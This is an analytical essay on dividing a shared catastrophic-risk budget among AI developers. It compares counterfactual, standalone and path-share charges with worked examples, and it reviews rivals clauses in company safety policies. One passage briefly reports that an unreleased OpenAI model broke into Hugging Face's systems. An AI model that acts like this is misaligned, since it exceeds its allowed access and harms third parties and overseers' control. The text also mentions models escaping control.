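# How to Charge AI Developers for a Shared Catastrophic Risk: Gross, Counterfactual and Divided Accounting

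## Shared risk budgets and what it means to charge a developer

A catastrophic risk budget is the largest total probability of AI-caused catastrophe, over a stated period, that a society or regulator will tolerate. "Catastrophe" here means the most severe kind of harm, which in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for managing such risks, covers existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. With a budget of 1% a year, society accepts at most a one-in-a-hundred chance each year that AI from any source causes such an event. Several companies build systems powerful enough to add meaningfully to this risk, and none of them controls the total, so keeping it within 1% requires working out how much of the budget each company has used. Different ways of calculating this can give very different answers for the same company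 in the same year.

Regulators in older industries put numbers on tolerable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of gaps in current practice, cites two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Both limits apply per unit of activity, so if airlines fly twice as many hours, the expected number of such failures doubles while every aircraft still complies. A risk budget limits total risk, and the limit stays at 1% however many companies release models.

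### A formal budget for one system

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, give the idea of a risk budget a precise form. CENTRY is a proposed method for estimating and controlling the risk of an AI system while it is in use. The two researchers define risk R as expected harm over a fixed period:

R = Σ L(ω) · p(ω)

Here ω ranges over the possible outcomes, p(ω) is the probability of each and L(ω) is the size of its harm. An outcome adds more to R if it is more likely or more harmful. If L is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for everything else, R is the probability of a catastrophe.

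Banerjee and Raju then split R among three components of the system (datasets, hardware, and models or algorithms). Each component has a maximum, the three maxima add up to the budget B, and the system must keep R at or below B. They describe each component as consuming part of the budget, and the monitor must track how much each has consumed at every moment. They also apply a stricter test that requires every component to stay within its own maximum. Suppose the maxima are 4 units for datasets, 2 for hardware and 4 for models, so B is 10. If the actual risks are 5, 1 and 2, the total is only 8, but the operator must still step in because the datasets have exceeded their maximum of 4.

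Nobody can observe these component risks directly, so CENTRY estimates them. The software predicts how the AI system will behave, measures the gap between the prediction and the actual behaviour, infers which component probably accounts for it, and updates its estimates. It can then restrict the system's use of that component. The proofs that the system will stay within budget require, among other conditions, that the estimated probabilities of an overrun are well calibrated. An operator can check calibration for frequent, small harms by keeping a record, but no such record exists for a catastrophe. This difficulty affects every accounting rule, whoever applies it.

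CENTRY's budget covers all kinds of harm from a single AI system. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that components could be added for interactions among several AI systems, but they do not work that version out, and they do not treat rival companies as components the way they treat datasets and hardware. They do not claim that the components cause harm independently, or that behaviour alone reveals how much each contributes. Where components interact, the rating procedure assigns their joint effect to one or another of them. This is a bookkeeping convention within one system, but among competing companies the joint effect may be most of the risk, in which case the convention determines who may release a model and who pays.

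### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Companies rarely try to state the total risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) distinguish absolute risk, the total amount, from marginal risk, the difference between the risk and some baseline. A baseline is the state of the world against which someone measures a developer's risk. They think the marginal approach is generally sensible because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence for estimating an absolute probability. Testers can still learn, for example, that a model helps a novice more than a search engine does without knowing how many novices want to build a weapon.

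Four baselines matter most for what follows:

- **No AI.** The comparison is with a world in which the would-be attacker has no AI model at all.
- **A past date.** Anthropic does this in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, where the company gives as an example a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- **The developer's own last model.** The UK's AI Security Institute made this comparison when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
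- **A rival's model.** The question becomes what the new model adds to what competitors already offer.

Evaluators also compare models with humans on particular tasks, but this measures ability and does not by itself show whether the world is more or less risky.

The choice of baseline can affect an estimate of marginal risk more than any other factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly probability of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1.0% with a new model on the market. Without it, the probability would be 0.9% if attackers could use the other models now available, 0.2% if they had only the models of 2023, and 0.1% if they had no AI. The new model's marginal risk is then 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 percentage points, and three analysts who agree on every fact could report three different figures. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers'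 safety policies, found that the policies do not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use.

"Absolute risk" is also ambiguous. Anthropic commits to reporting the absolute risk that remains from its models after safeguards, but it also writes of the absolute level of risk that AI systems impose industry-wide. A budget limits the industry-wide risk, so a company can report its own absolute risk with complete candour and readers still can't tell whether the budget has been exceeded. Anthropic also uses "marginal" more narrowly than GovAI does. It uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose, which amounts to choosing a rival's model as the baseline.

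### Gross and counterfactual charges

A charge is the part of the risk budget that a developer has used under some accounting rule. It need not involve money.

A gross charge counts all the risk that a developer's own systems pose and deducts nothing for what rivals do. Two ways to measure it are standalone risk and path share. Standalone risk is the risk that would exist if this developer were the only one. Path share is the probability that a catastrophe happens through this developer's systems, with the rivals in place. The two can differ by a lot. If several companies offer equally dangerous models but nearly all attackers use the best-known one, the companies have the same standalone risk, but that model's developer has by far the largest path share.

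A counterfactual charge is the total risk with the developer present minus the total risk with the developer absent and its rivals unchanged. It is a form of marginal risk whose baseline is today's world without that company, and it covers everything the company does, not only its latest model.

A counterfactual charge, as defined here, holds rivals unchanged, so it leaves out a developer's effects on them, whether good or bad. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic, the company Amodei runs, could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company "didn't exist". If effects on rivals counted, this would seem to imply a charge below zero. The argument depends largely on those effects: other companies adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they improve their practices when job candidates turn them down for a more careful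 employer. Holding rivals unchanged excludes most of that benefit, and also excludes a harm Amodei concedes, which is that being ahead accelerates the field. Whether a charge should count such effects is open to debate.

Other rules divide the total risk among the developers, or combine a gross charge with a counterfactual one. A small example is enough to compare all the rules. Suppose three developers have interchangeable models and share a risk budget of 1% a year. If at least one of them releases an unguarded model, meaning one without effective safeguards against misuse, the risk of catastrophe is 3% a year. Further unguarded releases don't raise the risk, since anyone who wants to misuse such a model needs only one. A single release therefore puts the total at three times the budget, and the total stays within the budget only if all three developers hold back.

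The example is deliberately extreme. Real models are not perfectly interchangeable, and some dangers grow with each new model. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models could double that chance. The extreme case is still the right place to start because that is where the accounting rules' results differ most.

### What the charge is for

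A company deciding on a release, an insurer setting a fee and a regulator watching the total risk all want a number for each developer, but not necessarily the same number. Much of the dispute over accounting rules comes from people having different uses in mind.

Someone deciding whether to allow a release needs to know what the decision will change. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, holding this one back may not make anyone safer. In their safety policies, Anthropic and OpenAI both give a version of this reason for keeping the option to relax their safeguards.

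A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what any one of them could pay. It is modeled on American state guaranty associations, through which the remaining insurers cover the claims of one that has failed. Any such scheme has to divide the bill into shares that add up to the total. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) instead proposes that developers pay the government a mandatory fee for indemnity before anything goes wrong, priced by the risk they pose. The risk estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers, with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to reward honest answers. The fee is meant to get developers to take the right amount of care, so it has to fall when a developer becomes safer, but the fees need not add up to any particular total.

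A regulator checking that the total stays within budget has a stricter requirement, because either the charges must add up to the total or the regulator must track the total some other way. Proposals for monitoring the whole AI sector show how hard it is to find a quantity that adds up. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a plan modelled on bank regulation, in which a coordinator scores each deployed model by multiplying its effective training compute, its autonomy and its reach. Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the sector, so the scale moves with the frontier. This is a defect for a fixed budget, because the autonomy scores would not change if every system in the sector became twice as autonomous. The paper counts the moving scale as an advantage, and it may well be one for comparing companies.

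*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) avoids the problem by capping the computing operations that companies use to run models for consumers, which engineers can count. A public body would hand out allowances under an annual cap. The paper contrasts this with credit programmes for pollution, in which each company has a baseline but nobody caps the total, so emissions can still rise as an economy grows. A cap on computation is not a cap on risk, since a small amount of computing can do far more harm than a large amount. But the same contrast applies to risk, because if regulators hold each AI company to its own baseline and nobody adds up the results, every company can comply while total risk rises.

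Anthropic's reporting already separates two of these uses. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's periodic Risk Reports assess both overall and marginal risk, so it can signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still decide to proceed. A critic who says the total exceeds any sensible limit and a company that says stopping alone would not reduce it may both be right, but nobody is responsible for acting on the total.

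### Where the choice of rule shows today

No regulator appears to run a risk budget shared among AI developers, and the five principles that Amodei proposed for American legislation in November 2026 do not include one. Those principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and a managed pace for the frontier. Williams and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act leaves it unclear whether a company may measure its risk against competitors. The accompanying code of practice seems to allow this for security measures when the comparison is with openly available models.

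For now, the choice of rule shows mainly in the safety policies that companies write for themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that these policies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards, and do not express risk as a likelihood and severity of harm. They seldom give a figure that could be compared with a budget. Some policies do include a baseline, however. Of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted at least six that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company that writes such a clause has chosen a rule for charging itself, although nobody has yet set the budget, and it also applies that rule itself. For example, when a marginal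 risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, but not from any regulator.

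## What the charges add up to under each rule

How much the choice of rule matters depends on how much the developers' risks overlap. If they barely overlap, every rule gives nearly the same charges. If they overlap completely, the charges can add up to zero or to several times the true total, depending on the rule.

Let N be the set of all developers and S any group of them. Write v(S) for the probability of a catastrophe in a year when only the developers in S are active. Then v(N) is the true total, and v(∅), the risk with no developers at all, is zero. For a developer i, with N∖i standing for everybody except i:

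standalone risk = v({i})

counterfactual charge = v(N) − v(N∖i)

path share = the probability, with all of N active, that a catastrophe happens through i's systems

Knowing v for every group is enough to calculate the standalone risks and the counterfactual charges, but not the path shares, which also depend on whose model an attacker picks or whose system fails first. If we charge each catastrophe entirely to the developer whose system actually causes it, even when other developers' systems could have caused it, the path shares add up to v(N).

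In each case below, a regulator adds up the charges and compares the sum with the 1% budget.

### Four cases

In the three-developer example, v(S) is 3% for any group with at least one member. If one developer disappears, the risk is still 3%, so each counterfactual charge is 3% − 3% = 0. The charges add up to zero, and the regulator concludes that nobody has used any of the budget. The standalone risks are 3% each and add up to 9%, which correctly puts the total over budget but is three times the actual risk. If attackers choose among the three models at random, the path shares are 1% each and add up to 3%. If every attacker prefers the same model, its developer has a path share of 3% and the others have none, so the sum is still 3%.

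Overstating the total is also a problem. If the shared risk were 0.5% instead of 3%, society would be well within its budget, but the standalone risks would add up to 1.5% and the regulator would tell a developer to stop.

Now suppose that each of three developers independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is v(N) = 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%. With two developers it is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%, so each counterfactual charge is 0.98%, and the three add up to 2.94%. The standalone risks add up to 3.00% and the path shares to 2.97%. All three totals are about three times the budget, and nobody can estimate catastrophic risk finely enough to tell them apart. They differ only because there is about a 0.03% chance that two or more developers cause a catastrophe in the same year.

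In the third case, two developers' systems are dangerous only together. One model can design a pathogen but can't help anybody make it, and the other can run a laboratory but can't design anything. Either alone poses no risk, and the two together pose a risk of 3%. Removing either developer removes all of the risk, so each counterfactual charge is 3% and the sum is 6%. The standalone risks add up to zero, so a regulator who relied on them would conclude that the developers had used none of the risk budget. Path shares can't assign the catastrophe to just one developer, because it happens through both systems. The regulator must either charge both in full, which gives 6%, or divide the 3% between them. The Shapley value, which averages what each developer adds to the risk over all orders of arrival, gives 1.5% each.

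*Strategy-proof and Efficient Job Matching with Participation Constraints* (Bikhchandani and Mishra, 2026) describes the same problem with wages. A firm earns 10 if it employs two workers and nothing if it employs only one. Leaving aside the burden of the work on the workers, each adds 10, so a firm that pays both of them what they add pays 20 and loses 10. The same problem arises in epidemiology. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions of a disease that would disappear if each exposure were removed can add up to more than 100%. For example, if a disease requires two exposures together, removing either one prevents every case, so each exposure's fraction is 100%.

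The fourth case comes from an online discussion of marginal risk and has much larger numbers. Each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first such AI decides the outcome, with a 10% chance that it is safe and prevents any later, dangerous one from arising. The chance that at least one developer builds such an AI is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, so the total risk is 0.9 × 99.2% = 89.28%. With two developers it is 86.4%. Each counterfactual charge is the difference, 2.88%, and the three charges add up to 8.64%. Each developer's path share is 29.76%, exactly a third of the total, which is about what one might have expected. The standalone risks are 72% each and add up to 216%, which exceeds the maximum possible probability of 100%.

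The example doesn't state a period, but under every rule the charges add up to far more than a 1% budget for whatever period it covers. Under the counterfactual rule, that changes as more developers enter. With four developers, each charge falls to 0.58% and the sum to 2.3%. With five, each charge is 0.12% and the sum is 0.58%, which is within the budget even though the total risk has risen to almost 90%.

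| Case | True total | Sum of counterfactual charges | Sum of standalone risks | Sum of path shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three interchangeable developers | 3% (over budget) | 0% (within) | 9% (over) | 3% (over) |
| Three independent risks of 1% | 2.97% (over) | 2.94% (over) | 3.00% (over) | 2.97% (over) |
| Two complements | 3% (over) | 6% (over) | 0% (within) | 3% if divided, 6% if charged in full (over) |
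| Three developers, 80% each | 89.28% (over) | 8.64% (over) | 216% (over) | 89.28% (over) |

### Why the sums land above or below the total

Developers are substitutes, in the exact sense, if each adds no more risk to a large group than to a smaller group within it. In symbols, whenever S is part of T and i belongs to neither,

v(S ∪ i) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ i) − v(T)

Mathematicians call such a v submodular. If the inequality is reversed, the developers are complements. Of the four cases, this is true only of the pathogen case.

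For substitutes, the counterfactual charges add up to at most the true total, and the standalone risks add up to at least that total. For complements, both inequalities reverse.

To prove this, let the developers arrive one at a time, in any order, and number them 1 to n as they come. Let a_k be the amount by which the risk rises when developer k arrives:

a_k = v({1, …, k}) − v({1, …, k−1})

These increases take the risk from zero to v(N), so together they equal v(N) exactly. When developer k arrives, the group already present is at least the empty set and at most everybody else. If the developers are substitutes, k therefore adds no more than it would have added to an empty field, and no less than it would have added by arriving last:

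v(N) − v(N∖k) ≤ a_k ≤ v({k})

Summing these inequalities over all the developers shows that the counterfactual charges add up to at most v(N) and the standalone risks to at least v(N). For complements, both inequalities reverse and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

In the 80% example, the first developer to arrive adds 72 percentage points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88, for a total of 89.28. The standalone rule charges every developer as if it had arrived first, and the counterfactual rule as if it had arrived last.

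Medical statisticians use the same adding-up step. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell, 2020) considers removing the risk factors for stroke from a population one by one. The amount of disease that each removal prevents depends on the order, but the amounts always add up to what removing all the factors together would prevent. The calculation also allows for one removal affecting other factors, as when a better diet lowers blood pressure. If v(S) similarly took account of how the remaining companies react when a rival is absent, the increases would still add up to v(N). The inequalities might fail, though, because a newcomer that sets off a race could add more risk to a crowded field than to an empty one.

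The statement about standalone risks is a special case of a lemma in *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (2010). By this lemma, if a function is submodular, the increases from adding each new player alone to an existing group sum to at least the increase from adding them all at once. When the existing group is empty, the separate increases are the standalone risks.

The statement about counterfactual charges needs only a weaker assumption than submodularity, which is that every group's total is at least the sum of what each member adds to it. Bikhchandani and Mishra call this condition "weak substitutes" and trace the idea back at least to Shapley in 1962. In one of their examples, with risk in place of output, the risk is 2% with one or two developers active and 3% with all three. Each counterfactual charge is 1%, so the three charges add up to exactly the total risk. A regulator might wrongly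 conclude from this that the three risks are separate, when the second developer to arrive adds nothing, the third adds 1%, and the standalone risks add up to 6%.

Real companies could easily be substitutes for one danger and complements for another. The result then guarantees neither inequality for the combined risk, so a regulator could not tell from the rule alone whether the charges added up to too much or too little.

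### Two readings of "gross"

In the three-developer example, the two measures of a gross charge, standalone risk and path share, differ by a factor of three. Cancer researchers have to make a similar choice. *Cancer outcomes research* (Kalager, Adami and colleagues, 2021) considers the proportion of women diagnosed with breast cancer before the age of 75. The real-world figure accounts for women who die of other causes first. The hypothetical figure is what the proportion would be if nobody could die of anything else before 75. Path share corresponds to the real-world figure, with the rivals' systems in the place of other causes of death, and standalone risk corresponds to the hypothetical one.

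Kalager and colleagues consider the real-world figure useful for planning health services and the hypothetical one useful for comparing populations whose death rates from other causes differ. By the same reasoning, path shares suit a regulator who wants the charges in a risk budget to add up to the total. As *Monitoring Temporal Trends in Cancer Survival* explains, real-world probabilities divide deaths from all causes into deaths from cancer and deaths from everything else, so each death is counted once.

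The same paper also shows the drawback. If a 50-year-old and an 80-year-old have identical cancer death rates, the 80-year-old has the lower real-world probability of dying of cancer, because something else is more likely to come first. A developer's path share can fall in the same way. If a fourth interchangeable developer releases an unguarded model and attackers spread evenly, each path share drops from 1% to 0.75%, although nobody has become safer, while standalone risk stays at 3%. A path share makes no explicit deduction for rivals but still depends on what they do, so standalone risk is the better measure of whether a company has improved since last year.

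### When developers fail together

The second case assumed that developers fail independently, but they train similar systems in similar ways, so a flaw in a common method could affect all of them at once.

Suppose that each developer's systems either cause a catastrophe in a given year or don't, regardless of who else is active, and that one failure is enough. Then v(S) is the probability that at least one developer in S fails. A developer's counterfactual charge is the probability that it fails and nobody else does, so the sums have simple meanings:

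sum of counterfactual charges = probability that exactly one developer fails

true total = probability that at least one developer fails

sum of standalone risks = expected number of developers that fail

The counterfactual sum never exceeds the total, and the total never exceeds the standalone sum, however strongly the failures correlate. Correlation of this kind makes developers closer substitutes and can't make them complements.

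In the earlier example, three developers each had a 1% risk. Now a fraction b of that risk comes from a flaw common to all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If we ignore the tiny chance of separate failures coinciding, the total risk is (3 − 2b)%, the counterfactual charges add up to 3(1 − b)%, and the standalone risks always add up to 3%. If b is 0.8, the total is 1.4%, which exceeds the budget, but the counterfactual charges add up to only 0.6%. If b is 1, the total is 1%, the counterfactual charges are zero, and the standalone risks add up to three times the total.

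Nuclear engineers have estimated such an overlap for a real site. *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper and Kuritzky, 2026) reports a study by the US nuclear regulator of a plant with two nearly identical reactors. Each reactor has a yearly core damage frequency of about 1.25 in 10,000, including about 0.13 in 10,000 for accidents that damage both cores. These figures imply standalone risks that add up to 2.50 in 10,000, a true total of 2.37 and counterfactual charges that add up to 2.24. The choice of rule therefore makes little difference to the total for the site.

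In the two strongest earthquake categories, every accident that damages one core also damages the other, so each reactor's counterfactual charge is zero and the standalone risks add up to twice the total. Some of this overlap comes from the model. The analysts had little data on whether similar equipment in the two units would fail together, so for many failures they assumed that it would. They judged from preliminary calculations that this did not exaggerate the risk by much. A budget for catastrophes is mostly a budget for extreme events, so overlap between AI developers could matter even if it is small on average.

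Failures that coincide may also do more harm. Seong, Heo and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of the technical status of multiunit risk assessment*, point out that if each reactor's own risk stays the same, accidents at a site become less frequent as the dependence between its reactors grows. But two reactors that fail together release twice as much radioactive material, and the damage could more than double if the dose crosses a threshold for human health. They conclude the net effect on risk is ambiguous. A budget that limits only the probability of catastrophe accounts for the lower frequency but not the greater harm.

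So far each developer's own risk has stayed fixed while the correlation changed, but reliance on a common method can also raise that risk. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates why with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If harm requires all ten to fail, its probability is one in ten billion when they fail independently and one in ten when they always fail together.

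The two effects can operate at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three developers relies on two safeguards, that each safeguard fails in 10% of years, and that a developer causes a catastrophe only if both of its safeguards fail. If all six safeguards are independent, each developer poses a 1% risk and the total is 2.97%, as in the second case. If all six depend on the same technique and fail together, the total more than triples, to 10%. The standalone risks then add up to 30%, but each developer's counterfactual charge falls to zero, because the other two would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

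It is uncertain how far real safeguards share weaknesses. Dung and Mai examined seven AI safety techniques to see which of seven conditions could make each one fail, such as developers being unwilling to accept a loss in performance. Dung and Mai tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses are common to several techniques, with notable variation. Their analysis was theoretical and compared techniques rather than companies.

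There is some direct evidence that different companies' models make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of this correlation comes from Spiro's definition of an error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every model, so two models that answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is less open to this objection because it measures whether two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer.

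Even so, a claim that models agree too much depends on an assumption about how often independent models would agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the conclusion can change drastically with that assumption, and with the choice of models and questions. For instance, some questions are hard for every model, and an analyst who allows for this will attribute less of the agreement to similarity between the models. An analyst also cannot convert a correlation in forecasting errors into the fraction b. That requires an estimate of how often several developers' safeguards would fail in the same year and for the same reason, and ordinary forecasting mistakes provide very little evidence of that.

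## The case for charging only added risk

Counterfactual charges add up to zero in the three-developer example, although the actual risk is 3%. Several of the largest AI companies nevertheless compare themselves with rivals when they decide what safeguards to use. They argue that someone choosing between two actions should look at how the outcomes differ, and this argument doesn't depend on what the charges add up to. If a catastrophe is equally likely with or without a safeguard, the safeguard uses resources without any benefit.

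In the three-developer example, a developer is in this position once a rival has released an unguarded model. Safeguards take money and engineers' time, and they turn away some legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions resemble an attacker's. The developer would do more good by assigning those engineers to a danger it can reduce.

Williams and colleagues are wary of measuring risk against competitors, but they accept that this reasoning is intuitively appealing. They also mention a parallel in biosecurity. One more laboratory may add relatively little risk if several already work with the same virus, whereas work on a novel pathogen creates a new danger. They note that these laboratories operate under much stricter regulation than AI companies do.

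The counterexample is an airline that asks a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. No regulator would agree, but a defender of added-risk accounting can reasonably reply that the argument applies only where developers are substitutes for one another, and that airlines are not substitutes in this sense. One airline's crashes add to another's, so an airline that neglects maintenance raises the number of deaths whatever its competitors do.

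### Marginal risk in the debate on open models

This reasoning became prominent in AI policy through a dispute about open models. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it unsupervised. The developer can't recall it afterwards. People who wanted restrictions often pointed to evidence that such a model could give information useful for building a weapon.

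In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues objected that such evidence is incomplete. If a search engine supplies the same information, restricting the model sacrifices the model's benefits without preventing any attacks. They asked instead how much risk open models add to the risk that existing technologies and closed models already pose.

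Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing how much risk open models add. An analyst identifies the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and describes existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend itself against the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, including work on bioweapons and cyberattacks, and concluded that the research was too limited to establish how much risk open models added. That is a criticism of the case for restrictions, but it doesn't show that the added risk is small.

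They asked about open models as a class, whereas a company compares itself with a rival. If the three developers' unguarded models in the standing example are treated as a class, removing them all lowers the risk from 3% to zero, so the class's marginal risk is the whole 3%. The added risk is zero only when an analyst removes one company's model and leaves the other two.

OpenAI compared its gpt-oss open-weight models with other open models when it released them in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a determined attacker might. The altered model performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its high-risk threshold. Compared with other open models, it might have increased biological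 capabilities slightly but did not substantially advance the frontier. Both results contributed to the decision to release. Only the comparison with other open models is an added-risk argument, and OpenAI did not have to rely on it alone.

### Rival comparisons in company safety policies

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, made only a narrow exception for rivals' actions. As Williams and colleagues recount, the company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with government. The reason was that Anthropic's AI might help to stop the bad actor.

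In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, and it kept the change in its May 2025 revision. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards. Anthropic no longer needed to show that relaxing them would help avert a disaster, only that the resulting increase in risk would be "small". It also said it would press for US regulation to bring total risk down to an acceptable level.

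The most detailed clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's policy on AI that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The first version, from 2023, had no such clause. Under the version of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its requirements when another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, on four conditions:

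1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the accompanying announcement, lists the same four conditions. The condition on overall risk is the added-risk argument, but the requirement to stay more protective than the rival doesn't follow from it. If the extra protection leaves the overall risk unchanged, it only burdens the developer. OpenAI justifies it separately, as a way to avoid a race to the bottom on safety.

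OpenAI's wording is also stricter than Anthropic's about timing, because OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has already acted, whereas Anthropic could respond to a forecast. Confirmation may be difficult. Williams and colleagues point out that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company that can't settle this for its own model will find it even harder to settle for a competitor's. It may also see only some of the competitor's safeguards, since companies keep parts of them confidential and outsiders can't infer all of them from a model's behavior.

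Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, made no comparison with rivals. In the February 2025 version, the company warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt ...". This makes its conduct depend on what others do, whether or not its own safeguards would make a difference. The company dropped the line in September 2025 but kept a comparison for security, meaning protection of a model's weights against theft. It may adjust the level of security if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". The added-risk argument is most persuasive here, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equivalent one is easier to get.

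Meta's framework of February 2025 comes closest to a pure counterfactual test. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a specified threat scenario, and a model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this test in practice. Read literally, the test lets a rival's release change whether a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons instead measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021. A rival can't change that classification, but it can affect which safeguards OpenAI then requires.

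Microsoft and Amazon also published their first frameworks in February 2025, and both are vaguer. Microsoft considers "the marginal capability uplift" a model provides over other tools and information, including "currently available open-weights models". Amazon asks whether a model provides material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other companies' models. Neither company says what it would do if the uplift were small.

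### What has become of OpenAI's clause

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company's models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the framework, which mostly dates from 2023. An unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The clause on rivals is one of the newer parts, so the framework's age is not a reason to expect OpenAI to remove that clause.

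OpenAI continued to use the framework after the announcement. *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, classified the company's Astra model as its first to reach the critical level for cybersecurity, and its link to the framework still led to the announcement of April 2025. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for documenting the safety of training runs as work in progress. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, retains the framework's risk categories and its high and critical levels. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026, so the clause apparently still stands, but it is unclear whether the new version will keep it.

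OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its safeguards to those of rivals, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has no provision for doing so. That document describes how the company complies with Californian and European law. In it, OpenAI undertakes that if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, it will not deploy the model until further measures reduce that risk. The document supplements the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the new one. Someone who reads only the new document could get the impression that OpenAI has already abandoned the right to adjust.

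### Stopping alone

The earlier clauses rest on the claim that one company's restraint may achieve little. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it went further and argued that such restraint could make matters worse. Its argument was that if one careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace for the whole industry, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic therefore separated the measures it would take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

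This is a collective action problem. Every party might prefer that everyone hold back, but none gains by holding back alone. A company can therefore refuse to pause alone and still consistently call for a rule that makes everyone pause.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports a similar argument from OpenAI that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further.

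Unlike the simpler argument, Anthropic's needs an assumption about how rivals react. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total risk is 3% with the careful developer active and would be 2.8% if it stopped and its rivals carried on as before. Its counterfactual charge is 0.2 percentage points. Now suppose its customers and researchers would move to less careful companies, raising the risk by 0.5 percentage points. The total would then be 3.3% if the developer stopped, so it would reduce the total risk by staying active.

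This result depends on that half a point. If the true figure were 0.1, stopping would reduce the total to 2.9%. Rivals might also slow down once they no longer face pressure from a leading competitor. Stopping alone could be harmful, but a company needs evidence about its rivals' likely reactions to show that it would be. The company also has an obvious interest in concluding that it should continue.

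The argument also doesn't apply equally to every danger. Axios reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tightened security. OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. But someone who cares only about added risk could still support the pause, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own models less likely to break out of a test.

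### From choosing an action to measuring a budget

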